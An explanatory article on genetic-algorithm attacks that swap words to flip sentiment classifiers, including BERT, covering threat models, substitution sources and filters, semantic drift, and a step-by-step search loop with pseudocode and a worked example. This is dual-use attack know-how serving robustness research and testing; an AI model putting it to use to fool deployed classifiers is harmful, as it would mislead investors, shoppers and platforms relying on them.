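# Genetic search for word substitutions that flip sentiment classifiers

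## Sentiment classifiers, adversarial examples and genetic algorithms

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text by the opinion it expresses, usually as positive or negative. Websites use them to summarize customer reviews, and investors use them to gauge public opinion of a company. The label can change for reasons unrelated to the opinion. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence.

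An attacker can look for such swaps automatically, for example with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. The attacker starts with a set of slightly altered copies of a text, gets the classifier's score for each, and combines the most promising copies into new ones until one receives the wrong label. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack of this kind on movie reviews, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a recent variant.

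### Classifiers and their test sets

A sentiment classifier takes a text and returns a number for each label. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical commercial service, ParallelDots, which returns confidence values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The values sum to 1, and the label with the highest value is the prediction. Most research on attacks uses only two labels, so the prediction changes as soon as the true label's score falls below one half.

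The classifier under attack is called the victim model. In most experiments it is one of three neural networks, a convolutional network, an LSTM or BERT. A convolutional network responds to short runs of neighbouring words. An LSTM processes the text word by word and retains information from earlier words. BERT is a language model already trained on a large body of general text, which researchers then adjust to the task. Chatbot-style models can also classify sentiment, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) mentions sentiment analysis as one of their uses.

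Four collections of English reviews serve as the usual test sets.

| Test set | Texts | Average length in words | Training / test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | whole movie reviews | 215 | 25,000 / 25,000 |
| Yelp | whole reviews of businesses | 152 | 560,000 / 38,000 |
| MR | single sentences from movie reviews | 20 | 9,000 / 1,000 |
| SST-2 | single sentences from movie reviews | 17 | 6,920 / 1,821 |

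The figures for SST-2 come from Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, and the others from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. Other papers report different counts, probably because they split text into words by different rules. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), for example, gives 292 words for IMDB and 177 for Yelp. Individual reviews also vary widely in length. In the IMDB data that *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes, the shortest has 7 words and the longest 2,505. Some IMDB results cover only short reviews, since Alzantot and colleagues limited theirs to 100 words and Zang and colleagues used inputs of 10 to 100 words. Yelp's labels come from star ratings, with one or two stars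 counted as negative, four or five as positive, and three-star reviews excluded.

Longer texts give an attacker more words to replace. Jin and colleagues built an attack called TextFooler, which replaces the most influential words first. Against BERT, it changed 16.7% of the words in an average MR sentence, or roughly three words, and 6.1% in an average IMDB review, or roughly thirteen. It sent the classifier 166 queries per sentence and 1,134 per review.

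Attacks fail more often on short texts when the researcher caps the share of words that may change. Zang and colleagues discarded any altered text with more than 25% of its words replaced. Under that rule, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues flipped BERT's label on 87.5% of IMDB reviews and 66.2% of SST-2 sentences. TextFooler, which has no such cap, reduced BERT's accuracy to similar levels on the short texts in MR (11.5%) and the longer reviews in IMDB (13.6%).

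### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model errs although a human would still give it the original label. Jin and colleagues write this as two conditions. Let F be the classifier, X the original text and X′ the altered one. Then X′ must satisfy

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a function that measures how similar two texts are and ε is the lowest similarity that the researcher accepts. The original label should also be correct, since otherwise there is no right answer to lose.

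The clause about the human reader rules out substitutions that change the correct label. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" can flip a classifier, but the classifier is then right to change its label. Zang and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses a person's gender from a sentence. Swapping "she" for "he" changes the prediction, but the attack is invalid because the true answer has changed as well. Jin and colleagues also require the altered text to keep its meaning and read as natural, grammatical English. In the formula, Sim stands in for all of these human judgements, and how well a computed similarity can do that is an empirical question.

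In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to output one particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label counts as success. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two are equivalent when the only labels are positive and negative.

### Why small noise does not work on words

Text was an early target. NIST traces adversarial examples against spam filters back to 2004. But the methods that made the subject well known came from image recognition, and they rest on the gradient. Every classifier of this type has a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the right answer. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction and the rate at which the loss changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. An attacker with the gradient in hand can shift all pixels at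 once by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss. In its simplest form the recipe is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

with x the image, L the loss and ε a step so small that a viewer notices nothing.

This fails for text at two points. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word like "dull" can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so there is no gradient with respect to the word itself. An attacker can get around this by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words, which are continuous and do have a gradient. However, a slightly altered embedding will generally match no actual word, so the attacker has to round it to the nearest one.

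The image method also spreads its change over the entire input. Alzantot and colleagues object that replacing every word in a text with a neighbour would be obvious to any reader and would wreck the syntax. Even a single replaced word is visible, so an attacker cannot hide the change and must instead alter few words and choose substitutes that a reader accepts.

An attacker with access to the model's parameters can still use gradients. Roth and colleagues describe methods that compute the gradient once and use it to estimate which replacement would raise the loss most. This estimate is fast but approximate.

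### What the attacker can observe

Attackers differ in how much of the victim they can observe, and the choice of method depends on it.

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. The developer of a classifier has this access, and so does anyone who attacks a model whose parameters are public. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and says the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

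With score-based access, an attacker can submit texts and see the probability of each label, but cannot see the model's internals. Customers of a cloud service have this kind of access, and Li and colleagues used it to attack the text-analysis services of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. They also note that such platforms limit free use, so a practical attack must account for the price of each request.

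With label-only access, the attacker sees only the label the classifier assigns. An outsider who posts a text on a website is likely to be in this position, able to see only how the site classified it. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025), a paper on misinformation detectors, argues that many published attacks assume scores or other internal information that a real attacker would lack, and that they ignore rate limits and the cost of queries. The criticism also applies to sentiment attacks, since most of the genetic ones depend on scores.

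"Black-box" can describe attackers who receive labels or attackers who receive confidences, so readers have to check which a paper means. NIST uses the term for both, and Singh and colleagues use it for an attack that reads the victim model's raw output score for each label.

### The attack as a search

Morris and colleagues break an attack on text into four parts: a goal (here, a wrong label), a transformation that generates possible changes, a set of constraints that the altered text must meet, and a search method that selects which changes to try next. The transformation and constraints together define the search space, which is the set of all altered texts the attacker permits. The search method must find a text in that space that meets the goal.

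The space is large even for modest texts. Suppose a text has W replaceable words and each has T permitted substitutes. Every word then has T + 1 options, because it can also stay as it is. The choices are independent, so they multiply, and one of the combinations is the original text itself. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, accordingly give the number of altered texts as

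(T + 1)^W − 1.

If each word in a 40-word text has 4 possible substitutes, there are 5^40 − 1, or about 9 × 10^27, ways to alter the text. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 3 × 10^17 years.

A cap on the number of replacements shrinks the space a great deal without making it small. If the attacker may change at most 8 of the 40 words, one adds up the ways of choosing k words, times 4^k ways of replacing them, for k from 1 to 8. The sum is about 5.4 × 10^12, still around 170 years of work at the same speed. For a text of 20 words with the same cap of one fifth, which allows 4 replacements, about 1.3 million altered texts remain. Doubling the length has multiplied the possibilities by four million, and this is a large part of why long reviews are easier to flip under a percentage cap: there are far more candidates, and any one of them will do. (Real texts are less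 regular than this, since many words have no acceptable substitute at all.)

Exhaustive search is impractical for all but very short texts, so attackers use heuristics, which are rules that tend to lead to good candidates but don't guarantee them. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed a text that would have worked.

### Genetic algorithms

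A genetic algorithm works on a population of many candidates at once, and each round of replacement is a generation. A fitness function scores every candidate, and for a sentiment attack the score is usually the probability that the victim classifier assigns to the wrong label. Selection then picks parents, favoring fitter ones. Crossover mixes two parents into a child, and mutation makes a further random change, which introduces material that neither parent had. The children replace the old population, and the cycle repeats until a candidate succeeds or the search reaches the attacker's limit on generations.

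In an invented example, the original text is the negative review "The plot is dull and the acting is poor", and the population has three candidates. Candidate A replaces "dull" with "drab" and gets a probability of 0.20 for "positive". B replaces "poor" with "weak" and gets 0.25. C replaces "acting" with "performance" and gets 0.05. If selection is proportional to fitness, each candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the total of 0.50, which is 40% for A, 50% for B and 10% for C. A and B are therefore the most likely pair. Their child may inherit both replacements, "The plot is drab and the acting is weak", and may score 0.45. A mutation that replaces "plot" with "story" might then raise the score above 0.50 and change the label to "positive".

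Two replacements that each help on their own may not work well together. The child could instead have scored lower than both parents, and then it probably would not have been selected in later rounds. Crossover is used in the hope that good partial solutions combine well often enough to make it worthwhile.

This procedure only compares the scores of complete texts, so it doesn't need to measure how the score would change under an infinitely small step. It therefore avoids both obstacles that stop the image method, because it needs neither a continuous input nor access to the model's internals. However, it requires many queries. A population of 50 that runs for 20 generations requires 1,000 evaluations even if each candidate is evaluated only once. Alzantot and colleagues chose the method partly because genetic algorithms have a good record on combinatorial problems, though Yoo and colleagues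 later found that simpler searches often did as well or better on text.

### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack flips the label within its limits. Texts that the classifier already gets wrong do not count, because they would credit the attacker with the victim's ordinary mistakes. Some papers report the victim's accuracy under attack instead. If the attacker leaves the already misclassified texts alone, one figure follows from the other:

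success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ original accuracy).

BERT's fall from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR under TextFooler, for instance, corresponds to a success rate of about 87%.

The modification rate is the share of words in a text that the attacker replaced. For example, replacing three words in a 20-word sentence gives a rate of 15%. Papers usually report the average over many texts. Many attacks also have a maximum rate, and a flipped label counts as a failure if the attacker exceeded it.

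The query count is the number of times the attacker asks the victim for a prediction, and the query budget is the maximum allowed. Yoo and colleagues use the query count to approximate running time, but the measure is imperfect because generating substitutions also takes time. Singh and colleagues compared their genetic attack with BAE, which draws its substitutes from BERT. Against a convolutional network on MR, the genetic attack made about 92 queries per text and BAE about 59. Yet on a subset of MR, the genetic attack finished in 66 seconds, while BAE took 666 seconds.

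These numbers mean little on their own. Yoo and colleagues stress that an attacker who accepts looser synonyms or a higher modification rate has a larger search space and will succeed more often, even if the search method is no better. None of the three measures shows whether the altered text still means the same thing to a reader.

### Who would attack a sentiment classifier

Li and colleagues point to recommendation systems that factor the sentiment of reviews into their rankings of movies and products. Singh and colleagues point to investors who use automated sentiment analysis to help decide whether to buy or sell. They warn that a successful attack could lead to poor investments, though they do not report that this has happened.

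An adversarial example is useful only when someone wants a classifier to score a text differently from how people read it. For example, a company that must publish bad news may want trading software to score it as good. A seller who only wants a better ranking doesn't need one, and can post glowing reviews instead.

Developers can run these attacks on their own models to find failures before someone else does. Li and colleagues reported their results to the companies whose services they had fooled, and the companies replied that they would fix the faults in the next version. Morris and colleagues built software that lets a developer run published attacks against a model and then train it on the altered texts. Singh and colleagues recommend their own attack for offline tests in fields such as finance, law and medicine, where a developer may prefer the harshest available test even if some of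 the altered texts look unrealistic. A developer who tests in-house faces no query fees or rate limits, and so can run searches that would be impractical for an outsider.

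## Deciding which word substitutions are allowed

Before the search begins, the attacker chooses which words may replace each word in the text. These allowed replacements are the word's substitution set. A larger set gives the search more texts to try but also admits more words that change the meaning. The search can't make up for a bad set, because the fitness score usually doesn't measure how a text reads.

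*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines a set S(x, i) for each position i in a text x, containing the original word and its allowed substitutes. The search space is every text that can be made by choosing one word from each position's set. With the paper's sets, the median IMDB review has 10^31 permitted versions, and one review has 10^271.

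Most attackers build these sets by taking candidates from a source of related words and then filtering out the unsuitable ones. Neither step queries the victim model, so attackers can put as much effort into them as they like without using up the query budget.

### Counter-fitted word vectors

Alzantot and colleagues used word vectors, also called word embeddings, to find candidate substitutes. They started from GloVe, a public collection of vectors computed from which words occur together in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, so a word's nearest neighbours are usually related to it.

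Opposites also appear in similar contexts, so people write "an expensive restaurant" and "an inexpensive restaurant" in much the same sentences. In GloVe, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attacker who drew from that list would often reverse the opinion in the review.

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, developed a way to correct this. Their method starts with finished vectors and moves them, using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two vectors as

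d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The method then minimizes a cost with three parts, where a prime marks the vectors after the move:

- Antonyms repel. Each antonym pair adds max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)). A pair at distance 0.3 adds 0.7, and the cost disappears once the two vectors are at right angles.
- Synonyms attract. Each synonym pair adds d(u′, w′), so the cost falls until the two vectors point the same way.
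- Old neighbours stay close. Each pair of words that lay within 0.2 of each other in the original space adds max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)). If two words were 0.1 apart and end up 0.25 apart, they add 0.15.

The third part matters because the lists cover only some words. Without it, the method could pull a listed word away from all its unlisted neighbours and lose what GloVe had captured about it. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three parts equal weight and used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop.

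After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites are gone, but "afford" is a verb and can't replace "expensive". The vectors also still differ from human judgement. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity, counter-fitting raised GloVe's correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. Individual annotators average 0.78. Mrkšić and colleagues reached 0.74 by starting from Paragram, a better set of vectors, but the counter-fitted vectors still placed "groom" and "bride", and "dinner" and "breakfast", far too close together.

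Another weakness is that each word has only one vector, even if it has several meanings. Zang and colleagues looked up substitutes for "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped." The embedding method gave "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". "Shoemaker" is probably on the list because "cobbler" can mean either a fruit dessert or a person who mends shoes.

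### WordNet and HowNet

WordNet is a dictionary database in which people have grouped words by meaning, so an attacker can look up a word's synonyms. This avoids the antonyms and loose associations that come with word vectors. But WordNet lists few synonyms for most words and none for many others, including "pie" and many proper nouns.

HowNet is a database that labels each sense of a word with sememes, the linguistic term for the smallest units of meaning. It covers over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. Zang and colleagues allow one word to replace another if some sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as some sense of the second. For "pie", this produced more than 60 substitutes, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "ham", "popcorn" and "chocolate".

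Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate, but ham and pie are different foods. With only 2,000 labels for so many words, different foods can have the same description. This may be harmless in a sentiment attack, since swapping one food for another rarely changes whether a reviewer liked a film. It would matter more if the altered text had to report the same facts. The rule also requires only that two words share some sense, so it can allow a substitute that matches a sense the original word doesn't have in that sentence.

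Zang and colleagues also calculated the average number of substitutes per word from each source. The third column of the table below is for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Source of substitutes | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with a language-model filter | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
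| HowNet | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

Differences in the number of substitutes per word compound across a text. A text with ten replaceable words has about a million altered versions if each word has 3 substitutes, and about 62 billion if each has 11.

More substitutes generally meant more successful attacks. Zang and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2 with the same greedy search, which replaces words one at a time, and it flipped 56.2% of sentences with embeddings, 64.6% with WordNet and 74.8% with HowNet. But WordNet did better than embeddings despite offering slightly fewer words, so the number of substitutes isn't the only factor. Their genetic search results are harder to compare because the row for genetic search with HowNet is identical to the row for particle swarm search with embeddings, which looks like a copying error.

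### Masked language models

A masked language model is trained to fill gaps in text, and BERT is the best-known example. An attacker can hide one word of a review, run BERT on the rest, and take its most probable predictions as candidate substitutes. BAE and BERT-Attack both work this way. BERT can always supply more candidates, and they tend to fit the grammar of the sentence.

But a word can fit a gap without meaning the same as the word it replaces. Both "superb" and "dreadful" fit in "The acting was ___". Singh and colleagues give examples in which BAE's replacements are grammatical but aren't synonyms. In a review that called a film "powerful", BAE changed the word to "short". In another, it changed "tears" to "greed" and "melodrama" to "shame".

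Singh and colleagues tried to combine context with word vectors in their own attack. The attack uses up to four words on each side of the target to estimate a vector for the gap, then picks real words whose vectors are close to the estimate. It replaced "powerful" with "emphatic" and "tears" with "crying", which are closer to the original words than BAE's choices. But it also changed "figures", meaning people in a true story, to "numerals", so using the surrounding words did not reliably give the right sense.

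### Filters

Every source of substitutes includes some bad candidates, so attackers add filters. Morris and colleagues list the settings they used to implement published attacks in their TextAttack software, and four of these attacks show how much the rules can differ.

| Attack | Candidates per word | Limit on meaning | Check on grammar or context | Most words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 from counter-fitted vectors | word distance at most 0.5 | best 4 by language model | 20% |
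| Faster version, after Jia and colleagues | 8 from counter-fitted vectors | word distance at most 0.5 | limited fall in log-probability | 20% |
| BAE | 50 from BERT | sentence similarity at least 0.936 | part of speech | no cap |
| BERT-Attack | 48 from BERT | sentence similarity at least 0.2 | none | 40% |

The number of candidates depends partly on computing time. TextAttack now uses 8 candidates for BERT-Attack by default instead of the original 48, because using 48 made the attack too slow.

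In the 2018 attack, Alzantot and colleagues took the 8 nearest neighbours of a word and dropped any that lay more than 0.5 away in the counter-fitted space. They used straight-line distance because cosines gave no noticeable improvement. For vectors of length one, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875. The limit of 8 restricts how many candidates a common word can have, while the distance limit prevents a word with no close synonyms from getting poor ones. Jia and colleagues found that, under similar rules, at least 24,389 words in their 50,000-word vocabulary had no permitted neighbours.

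**Language-model ranking.** The distance limit doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence. Alzantot and colleagues therefore put each remaining candidate into the text, scored the result with a language model trained on a billion words, and kept the best 4. This removes some words that clash with their neighbours, but it sets no minimum score. If all the candidates fit badly, 4 are still kept, and if only 3 passed the distance limit, the ranking removes nothing.

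**Part of speech.** This filter allows a noun to replace only a noun, a verb only a verb, and so on, so it would reject "afford" for "expensive". Zang and colleagues apply it and also restrict changes to content words, which are mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They reduce each word to its dictionary form before the lookup and restore the ending afterwards, so "breaks" could become "smashes" rather than "smash". Alzantot and colleagues have no such step. Jia and colleagues also use counter-fitted vectors, and the altered reviews they print include "captures phrases" for "catch phrases" and "how period" for "how times". A coarse part-of-speech filter would still allow "how period", because "times" and "period" are both nouns.

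**Stop words** are very common words such as "the", "to" and "and". Most attackers don't replace them, because they carry little opinion and replacing them usually breaks the grammar. Alzantot and colleagues exclude common articles and prepositions. Singh and colleagues also exclude stop words, but report that their attack replaced "the" with "per" several times, so the exclusion evidently did not always work.

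A **sentence similarity** filter uses a separate model to turn the original and altered texts into one vector each, and rejects the altered text if the cosine between the vectors is too low. This can catch small changes that together alter the meaning. BAE applies the test to a window of 15 words, while BERT-Attack applies it to the whole text with a very loose limit of 0.2. Even a strict limit misses some errors. Singh and colleagues ran BAE through TextAttack, so the change from "powerful" to "short" presumably passed a limit of 0.936.

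Alzantot and colleagues allowed at most 20% of the words to be changed in reviews and 25% in the much shorter SNLI sentences. They note that a higher cap would lower the average quality of the altered texts. The cap doesn't ensure that each substitution is a good one, and one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a short review.

Tightening any of these limits makes the altered texts more acceptable but reduces the number of successful attacks. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports that limits strict enough to satisfy human readers lowered the success rate by over 70 percentage points.

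### Drift

To apply a distance limit, the attacker can measure each new word's distance from the original word or from the word currently in that position. The choice matters only if the search replaces the word at the same position more than once.

Suppose a review says "the acting is poor", and the search changes "poor" to "weak", at a distance of 0.4. Some generations later it changes "weak" to "frail", which is also 0.4 from "weak" but 0.7 from "poor". (The distances are invented.) A filter with a limit of 0.5 accepts "frail" if it compares it with "weak", but not if it compares it with "poor". When each new word is compared only with the one it replaces, k substitutions at one position can move the word up to 0.5 × k from the original. Jia and colleagues call this semantic drift, and point out that the 2018 attack allows it because it computes both the neighbours and the language-model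 scores from the current altered text.

Jia and colleagues grouped together all words connected by any series of permitted substitutions. One group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The distance limit alone therefore wouldn't prevent repeated substitutions from turning "good" into "bad". An attack might not get that far in practice, because the path may be long, the language model would block some steps, and the search runs for a limited number of generations.

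TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference* describes the same choice as a setting called `compare_against_original`, which each filter has. If it is true, the filter compares a new text with the original. If it is false, the filter compares the new text with the most recent text the search changed to make it. The option is true by default for the distance filter, but TextAttack's recipe for the 2018 attack sets it to false for both the distance limit and the language model, as in the published method.

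However, the recipe also includes a rule called `RepeatModification`, which forbids changing the same word twice. The filter therefore always measures a substitute's distance from the original word. The language-model check can still be affected by earlier substitutions, because changing neighbouring words alters the context. Overall, the recipe is a slightly stricter attack than the one Alzantot and colleagues described.

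Jia and colleagues removed drift by fixing every substitution set in advance. They compute the neighbours from the original text and allow each position to change only once. They also replaced the language-model ranking with a threshold. A candidate x̃ᵢ may replace the word xᵢ only if

log P(text with x̃ᵢ) ≥ log P(original text) − 5,

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the word and up to six words on each side. The 2018 attack used a slower model and could afford only one word on each side. If the logarithm is natural, the new rule allows a substitution to make the passage up to about 150 times less probable, which is lenient, but unlike a ranking it can reject every candidate.

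They also had a practical reason for this. Under the 2018 rules, changing one word can affect which changes to other words are allowed, so the search space has no fixed boundary. With fixed sets, the attacker can compute all the language-model scores once, before the search, instead of in every generation. Jia and colleagues also needed a fixed space to train classifiers with guarantees that cover every text in it.

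Fixed sets can produce unnatural combinations because the language model checks each substitute against the original surrounding words, not the other substitutes. In "he made a decision", "took" can replace "made", and "choice" can replace "decision". Each fits the original sentence, but together they give "he took a choice".

TextAttack's *faster genetic algorithm jia 2019* follows these rules, with the six-word window, the threshold of 5 and the comparison with the original text. It also limits changes to 20% of the words, whereas Jia and colleagues' search space lets every word change at once. Morris and colleagues expected the stricter language checks to lower the success rate. When they ran the faster version against an LSTM on IMDB, it flipped 73.0% of reviews and changed 4.0% of the words, compared with 97% and 14.7% in the 2018 paper. The two runs used different classifiers and samples,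 so the new rules may explain only part of the difference.

### Names and abbreviations

Word vectors handle proper nouns poorly even after counter-fitting. Singh and colleagues found that all the attacks they tested replaced names and abbreviations with others of the same kind. In news articles, the attacks replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities and the initials "T N" with other initials. One attack changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday". City names have similar vectors because writers use them in similar sentences, but a reader who knows the facts will notice that the claim has changed.

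Counter-fitting does little to separate words like "Melbourne" and "Sydney", because it pushes two words apart only if they are listed as antonyms, and a general dictionary doesn't list these as opposites. Mrkšić and colleagues found that the neighbours of "British" after counter-fitting still included "London" and "BBC". For a restaurant-booking system, though, they added their own antonym pairs, such as "Chinese" and "Indian", so that the system would not confuse two cuisines. An attacker could do the same for city names or weekdays, but would need to draw up the lists.

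The other sources handle names differently. WordNet has no synonyms for many names, so an attack that uses it leaves them unchanged, though Zang and colleagues regard the missing synonyms as a disadvantage. HowNet covers more kinds of words, so an attack can replace more of them. A part-of-speech filter doesn't stop an attack from swapping one city name for another, since both are nouns. Singh and colleagues suggest using named entity recognition, a standard technique for finding the names of people, places and organizations, so that an attack could leave those words alone, but they have not yet tested it.

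## Running the genetic search, step by step

The attacker starts the search after fixing the substitution rules. Alzantot and colleagues built their search from a routine called Perturb, which replaces one word in a text, and a loop that applies Perturb to a whole population of texts. The attacker needs score-based access and has to set five numbers. The 2018 attack uses a population of S = 60 texts, at most G = 20 generations, and the usual limits on substitutes (N = 8 neighbours, K = 4 final candidates, distance δ = 0.5).

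### The Perturb routine

Perturb takes a target label and a text, either the original or an already altered one, and returns the text with one word replaced.

1. Draw a word at random. Each word's chance is proportional to the number of neighbours it has within distance δ. Common articles and prepositions have no chance.
2. Take up to N neighbours within δ and keep the K that the language model ranks highest.
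3. Query the victim model with each of the K versions, and return the one with the highest probability for the target label.

Only step 3 uses up queries. The routine picks the position by chance and the replacement by testing.

If "terrible" has 6 neighbours, "dull" has 3, "plot" has 1 and no other word has any, their chances in step 1 are 60%, 30% and 10%. The weighting favours words with many substitutes because the best of six is more likely to help than a single option. But a word can have many synonyms and still have little effect on the classifier. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020) instead start with the words that matter most to InferSent, a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. This takes no queries to the classifier under attack, but the words that matter to InferSent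 may not matter to that classifier.

The 2018 paper describes the replacement both as one that raises the target probability and as the best of the K candidates. These descriptions conflict when every candidate lowers the probability. The public reimplementations accept only improvements. When there are none, TextAttack rules out the unhelpful word and draws another, while OpenAttack, a similar software library, returns the text unchanged. Rejecting unhelpful swaps saves changes for later, which matters when the number of modified words is capped, but it also prevents the search from passing through a slightly worse text to reach a better one.

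Accounts also differ on whether Perturb may change the same word twice. Jia and colleagues read the 2018 attack as allowing repeated changes, which they use to explain semantic drift. Wang, Jin and He (2019) write in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* that the attack changes each word only once, which they consider a weakness. TextAttack sets a word's chance of being selected to zero after replacing it. OpenAttack avoids changed words until it has changed every replaceable word in the text.

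### The full loop

The complete search, with the names of the steps written out, is:

```
population = S texts, each made by Perturb(original)

for generation 1 to G:
    for each text in population:
        fitness = victim's probability for the target label
    best = the text with the highest fitness
    if the victim gives best the target label:
        return best                          (success)

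    new population = [best]                  (carry over the best text)
    repeat S - 1 times:
        draw parent 1 and parent 2, each with
            probability fitness / total fitness
        child = at every position, the word of parent 1
            or parent 2, with equal chance   (uniform crossover)
        add Perturb(child) to new population (mutation)
    population = new population

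return failure
```

Carrying over the best text unchanged is called elitism. Crossover and mutation can both spoil a good text, and elitism ensures that the highest fitness never falls between generations. The preserved text takes up one of the 60 places.

The loop tests a population at the start of each generation and breeds a new one at the end, so it never tests the 59 children from the last generation. OpenAttack's code follows the same order. An attacker can avoid this waste by checking for a changed label inside Perturb, which has to query the victim for each candidate anyway. Checking there also ends a successful search sooner.

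### A worked example

The following classifier is invented. It gives each word a weight, adds the weights to get a sum s, and computes

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The weights are −2.0 for "terrible", −0.9 for "horrific", −1.2 for "dull", −0.3 for "subdued", 0.8 for "good" and 1.3 for "great". Every other word has weight 0. The text is "The plot was terrible and the acting was dull, but the music was good and the cast tried", which has 18 words. Its weights sum to −2.0 − 1.2 + 0.8 = −2.4, so the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.083 and labels the text negative.

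A population of four is enough to show the procedure.

| Text | Sum s | P(positive) | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0 |
| A: "terrible" → "horrific" | −1.3 | 0.214 | 1 |
| B: "dull" → "subdued" | −1.5 | 0.182 | 1 |
| C: "good" → "great" | −1.9 | 0.130 | 1 |
| D: "plot" → "storyline" | −2.4 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Child of A and B | −0.4 | 0.401 | 2 |
| The same child after "good" → "great" | 0.1 | 0.525 | 3 |

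None of A to D reaches 0.5, so the search continues and carries A over. Suppose it then draws A and B as parents, and crossover takes "horrific" from A and "subdued" from B. The child scores 0.401. Perturb then draws "good" and replaces it with "great", which raises the score to 0.525. At the next stopping test, the classifier labels the text positive. The search has changed 3 of 18 words, a modification rate of 16.7%. A cap of 20% allows 3.6 words, or 3 in practice, so this attack uses every change allowed.

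If Perturb had drawn "plot" instead of "good", the child would have stayed at 0.401 with all three allowed changes used, and any further mutation would have exceeded the cap.

Crossover works more reliably in this example than it would against a real classifier. Each word here adds a fixed amount to the sum, so two helpful swaps together always help more than either alone, which isn't guaranteed in a neural network. An attacker also doesn't need a population against an additive classifier, since they could make the most helpful remaining swap three times.

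### Making the first generation

In the 2018 attack, every member of the first generation differs from the original by one word. Perturb tests the possible replacements for a word and picks the best, so it normally makes the same choice whenever it draws the same word from the same text. A sentence with 8 replaceable words therefore yields at most 8 different texts however large the population is, so in a population of 60, at least 52 members are duplicates.

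Wang and colleagues avoid this by making one altered text for each word position, so their first generation covers the whole review without repeats and its size depends on the review's length. TextAttack's version keeps only the first 60 of these texts, so in a long review the first generation contains changes only near the beginning. Later mutations can still change the rest.

Singh and colleagues also use a population of 60 but apply mutation five times to each member, so each text starts with up to five changes. This makes the members differ more from one another, and some may already be close to a changed label. But five changes can use up the cap immediately. In the 18-word example, they would be 28% of the text.

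Mathai and colleagues list the combinations of original and substituted words and draw a random subset as their population of 64. They also include the original text. The starting texts therefore range from barely altered to heavily altered.

### Scoring texts and drawing parents

The 2018 attack uses the probability of the target label as its fitness, while Yoo and colleagues use one minus the probability of the true label. With two labels, these are the same number. Singh and colleagues try to reduce the gap between the two labels' scores. If the scores are probabilities, the gap is 1 − 2F, where F is the probability of the wrong label, so it ranks the texts in the same order from best to worst. Because a smaller gap is better, an attacker has to reverse it before using it to set the chance of selection, or the worst texts would have the most children.

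Fitness also has to become a probability of being drawn as a parent. Alzantot and colleagues divide each text's fitness by the total. TextAttack uses a softmax, which is

pᵢ = e^(Fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Fⱼ/T),

where Fᵢ is the fitness of text i, the sum runs over the whole population, and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the best texts, while a high one spreads them out. TextAttack's default is 0.3. For the four texts in the worked example, the chances are as follows.

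| Text | Fitness | Plain division | Softmax, T = 0.3 | Softmax, T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.214 | 35% | 30% | 56% |
| B | 0.182 | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| C | 0.130 | 21% | 23% | 10% |
| D | 0.083 | 14% | 20% | 4% |

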